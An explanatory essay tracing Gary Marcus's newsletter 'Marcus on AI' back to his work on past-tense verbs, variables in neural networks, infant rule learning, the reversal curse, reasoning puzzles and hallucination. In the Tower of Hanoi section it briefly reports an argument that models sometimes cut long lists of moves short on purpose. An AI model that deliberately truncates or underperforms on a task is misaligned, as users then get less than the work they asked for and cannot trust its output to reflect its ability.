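# The intellectual roots of Gary Marcus's newsletter "Marcus on AI"

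## The newsletter and the four earlier works

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker, with a thesis on how speakers inflect words. He later co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and has become one of the best-known critics of the current approach to artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 he has written a Substack newsletter, now called *Marcus on AI*, which has over 123,000 subscribers according to its front page. It is mainly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained to predict text and underlie today's chatbots and coding agents.

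The newsletter began as "The Road to AI We Can Trust". Reletter's directory entry *Marcus on AI*, from mid-2026, lists 524 issues and a founding date four years earlier. Marcus wrote one of the early posts, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), in reply to Nando de Freitas, an executive at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. De Freitas had declared on Twitter that AI was "all about scale now", meaning that the remaining progress would come from bigger models and more data. The newsletter still had its original title that December, when Marcus published *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022), which *Communications of the ACM* reprinted. The name probably changed between June and October 2024. The cognitive scientist Philip Rubin's dated bibliography, *AI Reading List*, uses the old title up to 30 May 2024 and the new one from 20 January 2025, and the blog beSpacific, in *LLMs don't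 do formal reasoning and that is a HUGE problem*, credits a post of October 2024 to "Marcus on AI".

Marcus repeats a few positions throughout the posts. LLMs do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on unusual ones; in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he calls them "lousy at outliers". They also hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, and Marcus told Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*, that nobody can reliably stop them by telling them not to. They lack world models, internal representations of things and their relations that a system can update and reason from. His example in the interview is the river-crossing puzzle, which he thinks LLMs botch because they have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat. His remedy is the hybrid or "neurosymbolic" system, which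 combines neural networks with an older kind of AI that works by explicit rules. He also holds that the industry has oversold its products and that governments should regulate them.

In slides from 2023, Marcus proposed regulating AI through a national agency in each country, an international agency, government-backed audits of systems already in use, and approval before any wide release, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. He had put pre-release approval first when a senator asked for his three main suggestions at a US Senate hearing. Typical headlines on hype in the *Marcus on AI* archive from autumn 2026 include "Will Generative AI do more harm than good?" on 24 October and one on 5 November announcing that the bubble "may finally have popped".

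Most of these positions appear together in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), a post of 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. Marcus called the news "truly, genuinely amazing", but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a proof-checking program that he classes as symbolic AI. He doubted that the method would work in medicine or business, and repeated that current AI is neither trustworthy enough for many uses nor profitable enough to justify the investment.

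### A verb, a network and a rule

The line of argument behind all this started with English verbs, and the past tense is still the easiest way into it.

A neural network is a program of simple numerical units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, its weight. Suppose that one input unit switches on when a verb ends in a *k* sound, and that one output unit ought to switch on when the past tense ends in a *t* sound, as "walked" does in speech. The output is the input multiplied by the weight. Say the weight starts at 0.2. For "walk" the input is 1, so the output is 0.2, where the right answer would be 1. The training program corrects the weight by a simple formula:

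new weight = old weight + rate × (right answer − output) × input

With a rate of one half, the weight goes up by half of 0.8, to 0.6. For the next verb, "talk", the output is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.4, and the weight rises to 0.8. The weight has come to reflect the pattern that *k* verbs take a *t*, without a programmer writing it down. Real networks have many units, usually with "hidden" layers between input and output, and need an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers. Verbs that sound alike switch on many of the same units, so a network tends to give them similar past tenses, which suits families such as *sing–sang* and *ring–rang*.

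A symbolic rule gets to "walked" differently:

past tense of *x* = *x* + *-ed*

Here *x* is a variable, a slot that any verb can fill. The rule works as well for a newly coined verb that resembles no other as it does for "walk". But it also yields "goed", so a speaker who uses it has to store "went" separately.

The two methods belong to traditions that are nearly as old as AI itself. Connectionism, the neural network tradition, began in the 1940s and 1950s with researchers such as Frank Rosenblatt. Symbolic AI treats thinking as symbol manipulation, which means computing with explicit symbols, variables and rules, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. By the late 1980s the debate had reached psychology, because some connectionists hoped to explain the mind with networks alone, without symbols. In the 1990s Marcus argued against this view, called "eliminative connectionism", but he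 did not object to neural networks as such.

Verbs became the test case. Connectionists tried to handle regular and irregular verbs with one network that worked by similarity. In 1988 Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that such a network made very odd mistakes. As Marcus recalled in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", errors that children rarely if ever make. Children do say "breaked" and "goed", and in 1992 Marcus, Pinker and several colleagues published a monograph on errors of this kind, *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*. Pinker and Marcus argued that a system driven by similarity handles the irregular verbs, while a rule adds *-ed* to everything else, including verbs that no one has heard before. One of Pinker's examples was a sentence in which Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev.

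In the newsletter, Marcus now describes that proposal as a claim that the brain is "a neurosymbolic hybrid". The wording is recent, but the work of the 1990s already had the two-part design. At that time it was a theory about people, and advice to engineers came later.

### From the mind to the machine

*The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus's first book, was published by MIT Press for cognitive scientists who were still arguing over connectionism. It built on his 1998 article "Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism", which reported that the simple networks of the day failed to extend a rule to cases unlike their training examples. As the book's subtitle, *Integrating Connectionism and Cognitive Science*, suggests, Marcus argued that the mind could be a large neural network and still manipulate symbols, which many people assumed was impossible. He described ways neurons could be organized to do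 this, and argued that such a mind explains language and thought better than one without symbols. He also sketched how this machinery might have evolved and how it might develop in the womb.

By the time of his next major statement the subject had moved from minds to machines. In 2012 a deep network had won wide attention by its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and deep learning had become the best-known technique in AI within a few years. Marcus had already voiced doubts in *The New Yorker* that same year. At the end of 2017 he wrote *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* as a five-year review, for researchers and also for what he called "AI consumers with less technical background". Its thesis is that deep learning is valuable but will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with the range and flexibility of human thought) unless other techniques supplement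 it. Marcus compared it to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers, wrenches and pliers. The core of the paper is a list of ten limits:

1. Deep learning is hungry for data, where a person can learn a made-up word like "schmister" (a sister between 10 and 21) from a single definition.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly: a system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
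3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as a clause inside another clause.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, which goes beyond what a text states outright.
5. It is opaque, since its millions or billions of weights carry no labels that a person could read.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge; one network learned about falling towers from pixels alone, without Newton's laws.
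7. It does not inherently distinguish causation from correlation, so it can pick up that taller children know more words without any grasp of why.
8. It presumes a largely stable world, and does worse in politics or economics than in the board game Go.
9. It works well as an approximation, but its answers often cannot be fully trusted: image classifiers had taken 3D-printed turtles for rifles.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee that a system which works in one setting will work in another.

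Nine of the ten headings limit their claims with the words "thus far"; the eighth, on the stable world, has no time limit. Marcus introduced the list as challenges for "current deep learning systems", which in 2017 were mostly classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories. He discussed the language models of the day, but in a footnote he excluded generative uses of deep learning, such as making synthetic images, from the paper's scope, and OpenAI's first GPT model was still some months away. He also saw the challenges as connected. Data hunger, poor transfer, weak inference and the ease of fooling a network could all, he wrote, be seen as extensions of one problem, generalizing beyond the training examples.

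*Rebooting AI* (2019), which Marcus wrote with the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, took the case to the general public. Most of the newsletter's original name came from the book's subtitle, *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. *How to Build AI We Can Trust?*, Skeptic's notes to a podcast interview with Marcus, summarizes the argument that AI's achievements had come in closed systems with fixed rules, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. Marcus and Davis concluded that AI would need a different foundation, with more attention to what human understanding involves.

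The fourth work is a debate between Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, held on the evening of 23 December 2019 at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. Vincent Boucher moderated, the organizers streamed it live, and the stated topic was the best way forward for AI. Marcus argued for hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, while Bengio wanted to extend deep learning towards deliberate reasoning. Judging by the readings he assigned, Marcus saw the debate as a continuation of his earlier work. Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio | Gary Marcus* lists among them parts of *The Algebraic Mind*, which MIT Press made free for the occasion, a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, the 2018 paper and the 1998 article. The two kept arguing in writing for days afterwards, largely over what the term "deep learning" covers, and in February 2020 Marcus expanded his side into a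 long paper, *The Next Decade in AI*.

### How the newsletter cites its past

Marcus openly connects the newsletter to these earlier works. In his 2022 post against de Freitas, he offers *Rebooting AI* as an example of the "fundamental rethink" that AI needs. On 22 September 2023 he wrote about a finding that LLMs that can name Tom's mother may fail to name her son, and the author note at the end describes *The Algebraic Mind* as his most important work. *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, which Mind Matters dates to 11 October 2024, discusses a study by Apple researchers who found that small changes to school mathematics problems disrupted LLMs' performance. In that post Marcus traces the central theme of his work "back to 1998 and 2001" and adds that what he argued in *The Algebraic Mind* "still holds". A second Apple study prompted *A knockout blow for LLMs* in 2025, where he describes the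 result as an echo of an argument he has made since 1998. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls that essay the most popular he has posted. In *Math is hard*, he connects the arithmetic errors of LLMs with the research on regular verbs, and says he had hoped to have his last word on the matter in 2001.

Marcus does not always remember exactly who said what. In the interview with Hoffmann, he says that he coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". But the 2018 paper opens with a December 2017 quotation in which François Chollet, then at Google, used the phrase about vision and speech. The wall metaphor is Marcus's own and predates the essay. In the first heading of the 2018 paper, he asks whether deep learning is approaching a wall.

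Marcus seems to rely on the 1998 article more than on anything else he wrote before the newsletter. In the post on outliers, he says he often thinks of it as his most important scientific article, and he credits the accuracy of his later predictions largely to what he learned from those small networks.

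## Variables and generalization beyond the training examples

The newsletter's complaint about outliers goes back to an argument about the human mind. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (the date is the paperback's), starts from rules that give every new input a new output, such as "copy the input" or "add *-ing* to the verb". He calls them universally quantified one-to-one mappings: they hold for every input, and no two inputs share an output. Nobody can memorize the answers in advance, so a person who applies such a rule to something unfamiliar must be doing more than recalling examples. The argument then runs:

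1. People extend some of these rules freely, even to items unlike any they have met.
2. Multilayer perceptrons, the simple layered networks of the 1980s and 1990s, do not do so when back-propagation trains them.
3. So the mind needs operations over variables, meaning rules that apply to whatever fills a slot, however neurons carry them out.

Marcus was still criticizing eliminative connectionism, not neural networks in general. He pointed out that a network wired to copy its input has essentially the same wiring diagram as a computer chip that does so. For him, the question was "not whether the mind performs operations over variables but how".

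### Why fifteen came out as fourteen

The evidence about networks came from a very small experiment. Numbers were written as four binary digits standing for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that 12 is 1100 and 15 is 1111. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with hidden units in between. Its task was to compute the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged. Marcus trained it only on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary. As he retold it in 2018, the network learned its training examples, say 2, 4, 8 and 12, and also correctly copied even numbers it had not seen, such as 6 and 14. It failed on every odd number. Given 15, it output 14. Marcus got the same result when he varied the settings and added hidden units and layers.

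The reason lies in the correction formula from the *walk* example. Marcus (2003), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, the book's second chapter, gives the version for networks with hidden units, which comes down to this:

change in weight = rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

The input unit for the last binary digit has an activity of 0 for every even number. Training changes the weights leading out of this unit in proportion to the error multiplied by that activity, so even numbers never change them, however large the error. The weights keep the random values they started with.

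The output unit for the last digit does change. Its right answer in training is always 0, so each correction lowers its output. Suppose its output is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and a hidden unit feeding it has an activity of 0.8. For an output unit of this kind, the error signal is (right answer − output) × output × (1 − output), here −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.125. The weight between the two units changes by 0.5 × −0.125 × 0.8, or −0.05. After many such steps, the unit outputs 0 for any input. When the input is 1111, the first three digits come out as 111 and the last as 0, giving 1110, or 14.

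What the network has learned about the other three digits doesn't help it with the fourth, because each output unit's weights change according to that unit's own error. The output units share a hidden layer, but each has to learn its own connections from it. Marcus calls this "training independence", and he calls the region of possible inputs that the examples cover the "training space". That space includes all the even numbers, including those the network hasn't seen, but none of the odd numbers.

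Marcus tried to answer the objection that it may be unfair to test a network on odd numbers when it was trained only on even ones. He built a second network with an extra input unit that acted as a switch. The network had to invert the digits when the switch was off, turning 1110 into 0001, and copy them when it was on. He trained it to invert all sixteen numbers, so its training included both values of the last digit, but to copy only the even ones. The network still could not copy 1111.

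Marcus said that the algorithm had done nothing wrong. The last digit is never 1 in the training data, so 1110 is a legitimate guess. But when he showed people 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and asked what should go with 1111, they said 1111.

The result also depends on how the network encodes its numbers. If a single unit represents the number x by its activity, the output is weight × x. Training on 12 alone would push the weight to 1, so an input of 15 would give an output of 15. Such a network almost inevitably generalizes, but it can't learn an arbitrary list such as a phone book. The 2001 claim therefore covered only networks that spread a variable over several on-off units and learn by local corrections like those of back-propagation. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), a later mathematical treatment of how networks learn identity, likewise finds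 that success depends on the encoding and the training procedure.

### What seven-month-olds do

Adults extend rules to new words. Marcus wanted to show that this ability appears early and needs little experience. In 1999 he and three colleagues published the infant study for which he is probably best known among psychologists. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that followed either an ABA pattern (*ga ti ga*) or an ABB pattern (*ga ti ti*). They then heard new syllables in both patterns (*wo fe wo*, *wo fe fe*), while the experimenters timed how long they looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Looking longer during the unfamiliar pattern would suggest that an infant had learned the familiar one.

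In three experiments with 16 infants each, 15, 15 and 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The second experiment ruled out a cue in the consonant sounds as an explanation, and the third, which set AAB against ABB, ruled out the mere presence of a repeated syllable. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect sizes as 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 standard deviations, which are very large for infant research.

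At least nine network models of the result appeared within a year. In Marcus's reading, the ones that worked contained variables, whether or not their designers said so. Thomas Shultz gave each word position its own unit and represented the word by that unit's activity, so a simple connection could copy any word. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained their network with an outside "supervisor" that checked whether two syllables were the same, which is itself a rule over variables. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus ran the most useful comparison. Their model succeeded only with a component that stored syllables and compared them with the current input.

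This argument risks circularity, since a critic can always relabel a successful network as symbolic. But Marcus had a test, which he sometimes applied in the laboratory, of whether the mechanism treats every possible instance alike. Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes had built a model without variables that matched the original data. It predicted that infants who had learned ABA would look longer at *fe wo fe* than at *fe wo wo* after some practice with the new syllables, but Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao found the opposite.

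The finding that all these models were built to explain now looks doubtful. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 20 reports with 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.40. This average is far below the original figures, though infants learned better from speech than from tones or shapes. They tested for selective publication and concluded that it could not explain the effect.

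Two replications followed, both with plans fixed in advance. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, using the same procedure and the original recorded syllables. The infants looked equally long at both patterns. Visser and colleagues used new syllables suited to many languages and analyzed 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months from 30 laboratories. They also found no effect, either overall or in 30 of their 31 samples, where the differences were not significant. Their Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect by about 30 to 1. That ratio depends on prior assumptions, but the interval around their estimate also leaves room for a difference of only about 3%, compared with the 40% longer that infants attended to the unfamiliar pattern in the first experiment of 1999.

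Looking time is an indirect measure, and infants who prefer the familiar could cancel out infants who prefer the new. Seven-month-olds may still learn such rules without these experiments detecting it. But the 1999 study, once the best evidence that people can do so from the first months of life, after two minutes of listening, is no longer strong evidence. In June 2025 Marcus still wrote that it "demonstrated" what infants could do, and he did not mention the Dutch result. The premise about people still holds, because adults do copy 1111 and inflect verbs they have never heard.

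### Variables that networks learn for themselves

The premise about networks has aged differently, since hardly anybody now builds the kind of network that Marcus tested. One change is weight sharing, which uses the same weight for many inputs. If all four digits in the even-number network had shared one copying weight, training on the first three would have taught the network to copy the fourth. Image networks do something similar with convolution, which applies one small set of weights to every part of a picture. Marcus granted in 2018 that convolution solves one class of problems like his, recognizing that an object is the same when it moves, but he didn't consider it a general solution.

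Attention, the central mechanism of LLMs, goes further. The model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, v, and at each position it computes a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The shares a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1. The model computes new shares for each text by comparing the words in it, using the same trained weights at every position. If the share of one earlier word is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, the output is close to that word's v, whatever the word is. This copy operation comes close to Marcus's definition of an operation over a variable. An LLM also represents an unfamiliar word as a series of familiar pieces, so its input rarely activates a unit that was always off in training. In 1998 Marcus trained Elman's sentence-prediction network on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", and it could not complete "a blicket is a", which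 any current chatbot can complete.

Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for such operations inside an LLM in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave sequences with the ABA and ABB patterns of the infant study to Llama 3 and traced which of its components produced the answer. They found that early attention components turn each word into something like "A" or "B", according to which words match. Later ones predict whether A or B comes next, and the last ones look up the word that letter stands for. The model developed these variables during training on text, without engineers building them in.

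The finding supports Marcus's 2001 conclusion that a system which generalizes in this way will turn out to contain operations over variables. He allowed for such a case at the time, writing that if other researchers' work on less local learning algorithms succeeded, it would be an open question whether they had replaced operations over variables or implemented them. But the finding counts against the newsletter's version of the argument. In his 2023 post on the reversal curse, Marcus describes LLMs as systems that "lack explicit variables and operations over variables" and so cannot extrapolate. If "explicit" means "put there by a designer", LLMs do lack them, but it no longer follows that they cannot extrapolate.

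Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, Webb among them, reach a conclusion less favourable to Marcus in *Whither Symbols in the Era of Advanced Neural Networks?* (2025). Psychologists inferred symbols in the mind from the way people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Neural networks now do similar things, so Griffiths and colleagues argue that such behaviour no longer shows that human thought is symbolic. They still see a role for symbols in describing the problems that minds solve, and they note that the networks learn from data that symbolic systems, such as human language, helped to produce. The two papers are compatible, and together they suggest that a general learner may acquire symbols, which would make hybrids a reasonable engineering choice but not a necessity.

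### The reversal curse

In September 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that LLMs trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail on "B is A". They trained models on facts about invented people, and the models scored about zero, no better than chance, when the questions were reversed. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

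Marcus called the result unsurprising and traced it to *The Algebraic Mind*. The link is stronger than the post makes it look. The book discusses Geoffrey Hinton's network for learning family relations, which had one unit for each person. Marcus argued that if the network learned that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon, it would not infer that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil, because learning in one direction does not change the weights for the other. Something similar seems to happen in LLMs, where training to predict B after A does little to improve prediction of A after B.

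The best reply is in the post itself, where Evans tells Marcus that a model that can't reverse a stored fact can do so when the same fact is in the prompt. So the model can reverse a relation, but it can't reliably store a fact in a form that works both ways. Marcus objects that nobody should have to ask in a special way to get an answer. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but in making it he concedes that the model can perform the operation. He also anticipates the reply that people too find it harder to recall things backwards, and answers that nobody would accept a calculator that was worse at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100 × 13 because people are.

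Developers can reduce the problem. Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta did so in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training models on text with the word order reversed and the names kept intact. This widens the training space but leaves how the model generalizes largely unchanged. Marcus made the same point in 2018 about altering and multiplying training images, and his account has held up well in this respect.

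### Outliers

The post on outliers makes the broadest claim from the least evidence. Marcus describes a driverless-car crash involving an overturned double trailer, which the system apparently failed to recognize because it had not trained on pictures of one. He wants machines to have a general rule, "don't run into big things", that doesn't depend on having seen a trailer in that position. He blames the "localism" of training, as he did in 1998, and adds that people now call the problem distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system trained on and those that arise in use.

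But these are different problems. The proof about even numbers concerns an input unit that never varied in training. A picture of an overturned trailer uses the same pixels as any other picture, in an unusual combination, and the equations don't imply that a network must fail on it. The 1998 argument carries over only as a rule of thumb that performance tends to fall as cases become less like the training examples. The rule is a good one, and engineers accept it, but it doesn't specify how much difference is too much, and companies seldom disclose their training data. Without an independent measure of similarity, a believer can attribute every success to similar training examples and every failure to their absence.

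Marcus puts the claim more precisely in the interview with Hoffmann, where he says that networks approximate functions without learning them. They have, in effect, a long list of even numbers but not the idea of an even number. The components that Yang and colleagues found are a counterexample in at least one simple domain.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this more directly in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave increasingly large puzzles to "reasoning models", LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A first-year student can write a program that solves the puzzle with seven or eight discs, but according to Marcus, Claude solved the seven-disc version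 less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never, and OpenAI's o3-mini did no better.

This drop to almost nothing is too steep to be explained by occasional errors over a longer task. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. A model that made errors at a constant rate per move and solved seven discs 80% of the time should solve eight about 64% of the time. If it solved seven 50% of the time, it should solve eight about 25% of the time.

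Alex Lawsen offered another explanation within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with Claude. He argued that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose, and that they did well when asked for a program that generates the moves. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. Under the reprint of Marcus's post, a reader reported getting a correct eight-disc solution from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Marcus takes most seriously the objection that many people fail at eight discs too. He answers that general AI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability, which raises the standard from thinking like a person to doing better than one.

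Neither reply accounts for a finding that Mirzadeh stressed to Marcus. When the team gave the models the solution procedure, so that they only had to follow it, performance did not improve. Operations over variables should make it easy to apply a given rule to any values. This result is the best evidence in the post for Marcus's view. His remark about training distributions is weaker evidence, since the web is full of solutions to this puzzle. The puzzle matters less than it did as a test of what current systems can do, because a model that writes and runs code can solve it in a moment.

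### Data, transfer and hierarchy since 2018

Three of the ten limits in the 2018 paper rest most directly on this argument, and they have fared unequally.

Marcus's claim about hierarchy has held up worst. He cited Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose 2017 networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar commands in new ways. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a network trained on a long series of small, changing languages could do this about as well as people. It still failed when a test required longer outputs or more complex sentences than its training had included, as Marcus would expect. But LLMs now routinely handle nested clauses and nested program code, so Marcus's phrase "no natural way to deal with" hierarchy no longer describes what they do, though hierarchy may not be built into them.

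Marcus's criticism of how much data deep learning needs still partly holds. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as the meaning of the made-up word "schmister". A present-day LLM can use the word correctly as soon as the prompt defines it. But acquiring that ability took far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the contrast with human learners remains, even if the evidence from infants is set aside.

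Marcus is still most nearly right about transfer. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Current models are much more robust, but the reversal curse is a similar failure, in which a model has learned a fact but cannot use it when a question reverses the order in which the fact was stated.

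## Hallucination, models of the world and trust

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) described how a neural network can also wrongly apply a fact about one thing to other things that resemble it. In the newsletter, he now presents that discussion as an early warning about hallucination.

### Aunt Esther wins the lottery

A kind is a category, such as dogs, and an individual is one member of it, such as Fido. People easily distinguish the two. Marcus imagines living alone in a cabin with a three-legged dog. Nearly every time he sees a dog, it has three legs, but he still believes dogs typically have four because he knows he keeps seeing the same dog.

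People also follow individuals through changes of appearance. In an experiment by Cristina Sorrentino, three-year-olds saw a stuffed bear in a bib and heard that it was Zavy. The experimenter then moved the bear, took off its bib, and put the bib on an identical bear in the original spot. When asked which one was Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear. Marcus gave the task to a multilayer perceptron, and its "Zavy" unit responded more strongly to the second bear. The network had no entry for Zavy, only units for features such as wearing a bib and being in the center. Marcus proposed that the mind has something closer to a database, in which each individual has an identifier "akin to a social security number" that stays the same when everything else changes.

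The lottery example comes from the previous chapter, on how minds store facts. Marcus trained a network on facts about 16 people, then on a single new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned the new fact, but it then also identified 11 of the other 15 people as winners.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the network represents Esther by switching on three units: "woman", "over sixty" and "lives in Ohio". The output "won the lottery" is the sum of the weights from whichever units are on, and all the weights start at 0. The right answer for Esther is 1, so the correction formula raises her three weights equally until each reaches ⅓. Aunt Elaine is also a woman over sixty, but she lives in Texas. Her output is now ⅓ + ⅓, or about 0.67, although the network has had no training on her. If any output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the network now wrongly indicates that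 Elaine won the lottery. In a database, adding the new fact to Esther's row would not change Elaine's.

The same overlap makes such networks useful. David Rumelhart and Peter Todd built one that, after learning that an emu is a bird, correctly predicted that it had feathers and wings. But after learning that a penguin is a bird that can't fly, it also classed the penguin as a fish, with gills and scales. In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues fixed this by mixing each repetition of the new facts with all 56 of the old ones. Marcus accepted that the fix worked but thought it hopeless as a theory of memory, since people don't rehearse everything they know whenever they learn something new.

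### A warning about hallucination?

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, a post of July 2025, Marcus says he warned in 2001 that AI without a database-like way of separating individuals from kinds would hallucinate. He says these hallucinations would be a form of overgeneralization, which he had called "an inevitable downside". The book's wording is "the inevitable downside", and the passage concerns small networks that psychologists had proposed as models of human knowledge, with no mention of hallucination. It comes from the chapter on storing facts, although its example of Esther reappears briefly in the chapter on individuals. Rumelhart and Todd had seen the problem before Marcus, who credited them with describing the penguin case.

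So the book correctly diagnosed one cause of false statements, but it did not predict how LLMs would behave. Another problem with the claim that it did is that LLM developers use roughly McClelland's method, on an enormous scale. They mix their training texts, so that the network keeps training on old facts alongside new ones. This seems to work for facts that appear often. Errors are more common where facts are rare, and some of them do resemble the Aunt Esther example. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), Marcus discusses the actor Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT had described as British. Shearer comes from Los Angeles, but he has a lot in common with British comic actors, and he played an English bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*.

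Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gave a statistical account that partly supports Marcus. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can infer one person's from another's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they calculated, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But they denied that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can answer that it doesn't know. They blamed the usual tests, which give no credit for admitting ignorance and so reward guessing. OpenAI, where three of the four worked, illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

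| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models knew about the same amount, but the newer one made about a third as many false statements.

LLMs also seem to learn something like Marcus's identifiers. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts about who lived where. The models marked each person and that person's home with matching internal tags, and swapping the tags swapped the answers. These models can therefore keep Esther and Elaine distinct within a single text. The knowledge stored in their weights is less orderly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, but that a familiar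 name suppresses the refusal. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognized his name and gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write.

Searching the web does not eliminate hallucinations. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found a significant fault of some kind in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Newer models probably do better, but it was fair of Marcus to call hallucinations "ubiquitous" in July 2025.

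The newsletter's fullest explanation of hallucination relies less on the 2001 book. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus writes that everything an LLM produces, true or false, comes from the same statistical reconstruction of likely words, and that LLMs never check it. He refers to the book only for "what a different generalization process might look like", a more modest and more accurate claim than the later one. The claim that LLMs never check their output is now out of date, since current systems can search for sources and run code to test an answer, though not reliably.

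Geoffrey Hinton replied that people confabulate all the time too, a remark Marcus quotes in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* makes the related objection that Marcus measures both minds and machines against a perfection that may not be attainable. Marcus answers that people say false things for other reasons, such as lying or forgetting, and that machines should do better than people, as with the Tower of Hanoi. His answer settles what to aim for, but it doesn't show that a system that generalizes could ever be free of such errors.

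### From trust to common sense

*Rebooting AI* turned these concerns into an argument about what AI would need before anyone could rely on it. Marcus and Davis start with jobs in which mistakes can do serious harm, such as driving or looking after an elderly person. A machine that does these jobs has to cope with situations nobody anticipated. Its training examples can't cover every such situation, for the reasons Marcus gave in 1998, so it has to understand what is going on.

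Marcus and Davis use "understanding" to mean having a world model that keeps track of who and what is present, how they are related and what is likely to happen next. A machine needs common sense to build one, meaning the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. Marcus gave examples in the 2018 paper from a review he wrote with Davis, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. The machine also needs causal knowledge, which lets it work out the effect of doing something new. The journalist Karen Hao, whom Marcus quotes in the July 2025 post, reports his view that this is why people who learn the rules of the road in one city can drive in many others.

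The book's examples from reading show how much a text leaves out. In a passage from Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy*, a boy asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, and Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket. A reader sees at once that he is checking for his wallet and had not known it was gone. Marcus uses a simpler story in *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay adapted from the book. Chloe and Alexander go for a walk, Alexander sees a cat and points it out, and Chloe goes to pet it. Chloe must have seen the cat, but the story doesn't say so, and Microsoft's prize reading system of 2018 could only find answers that were in the text.

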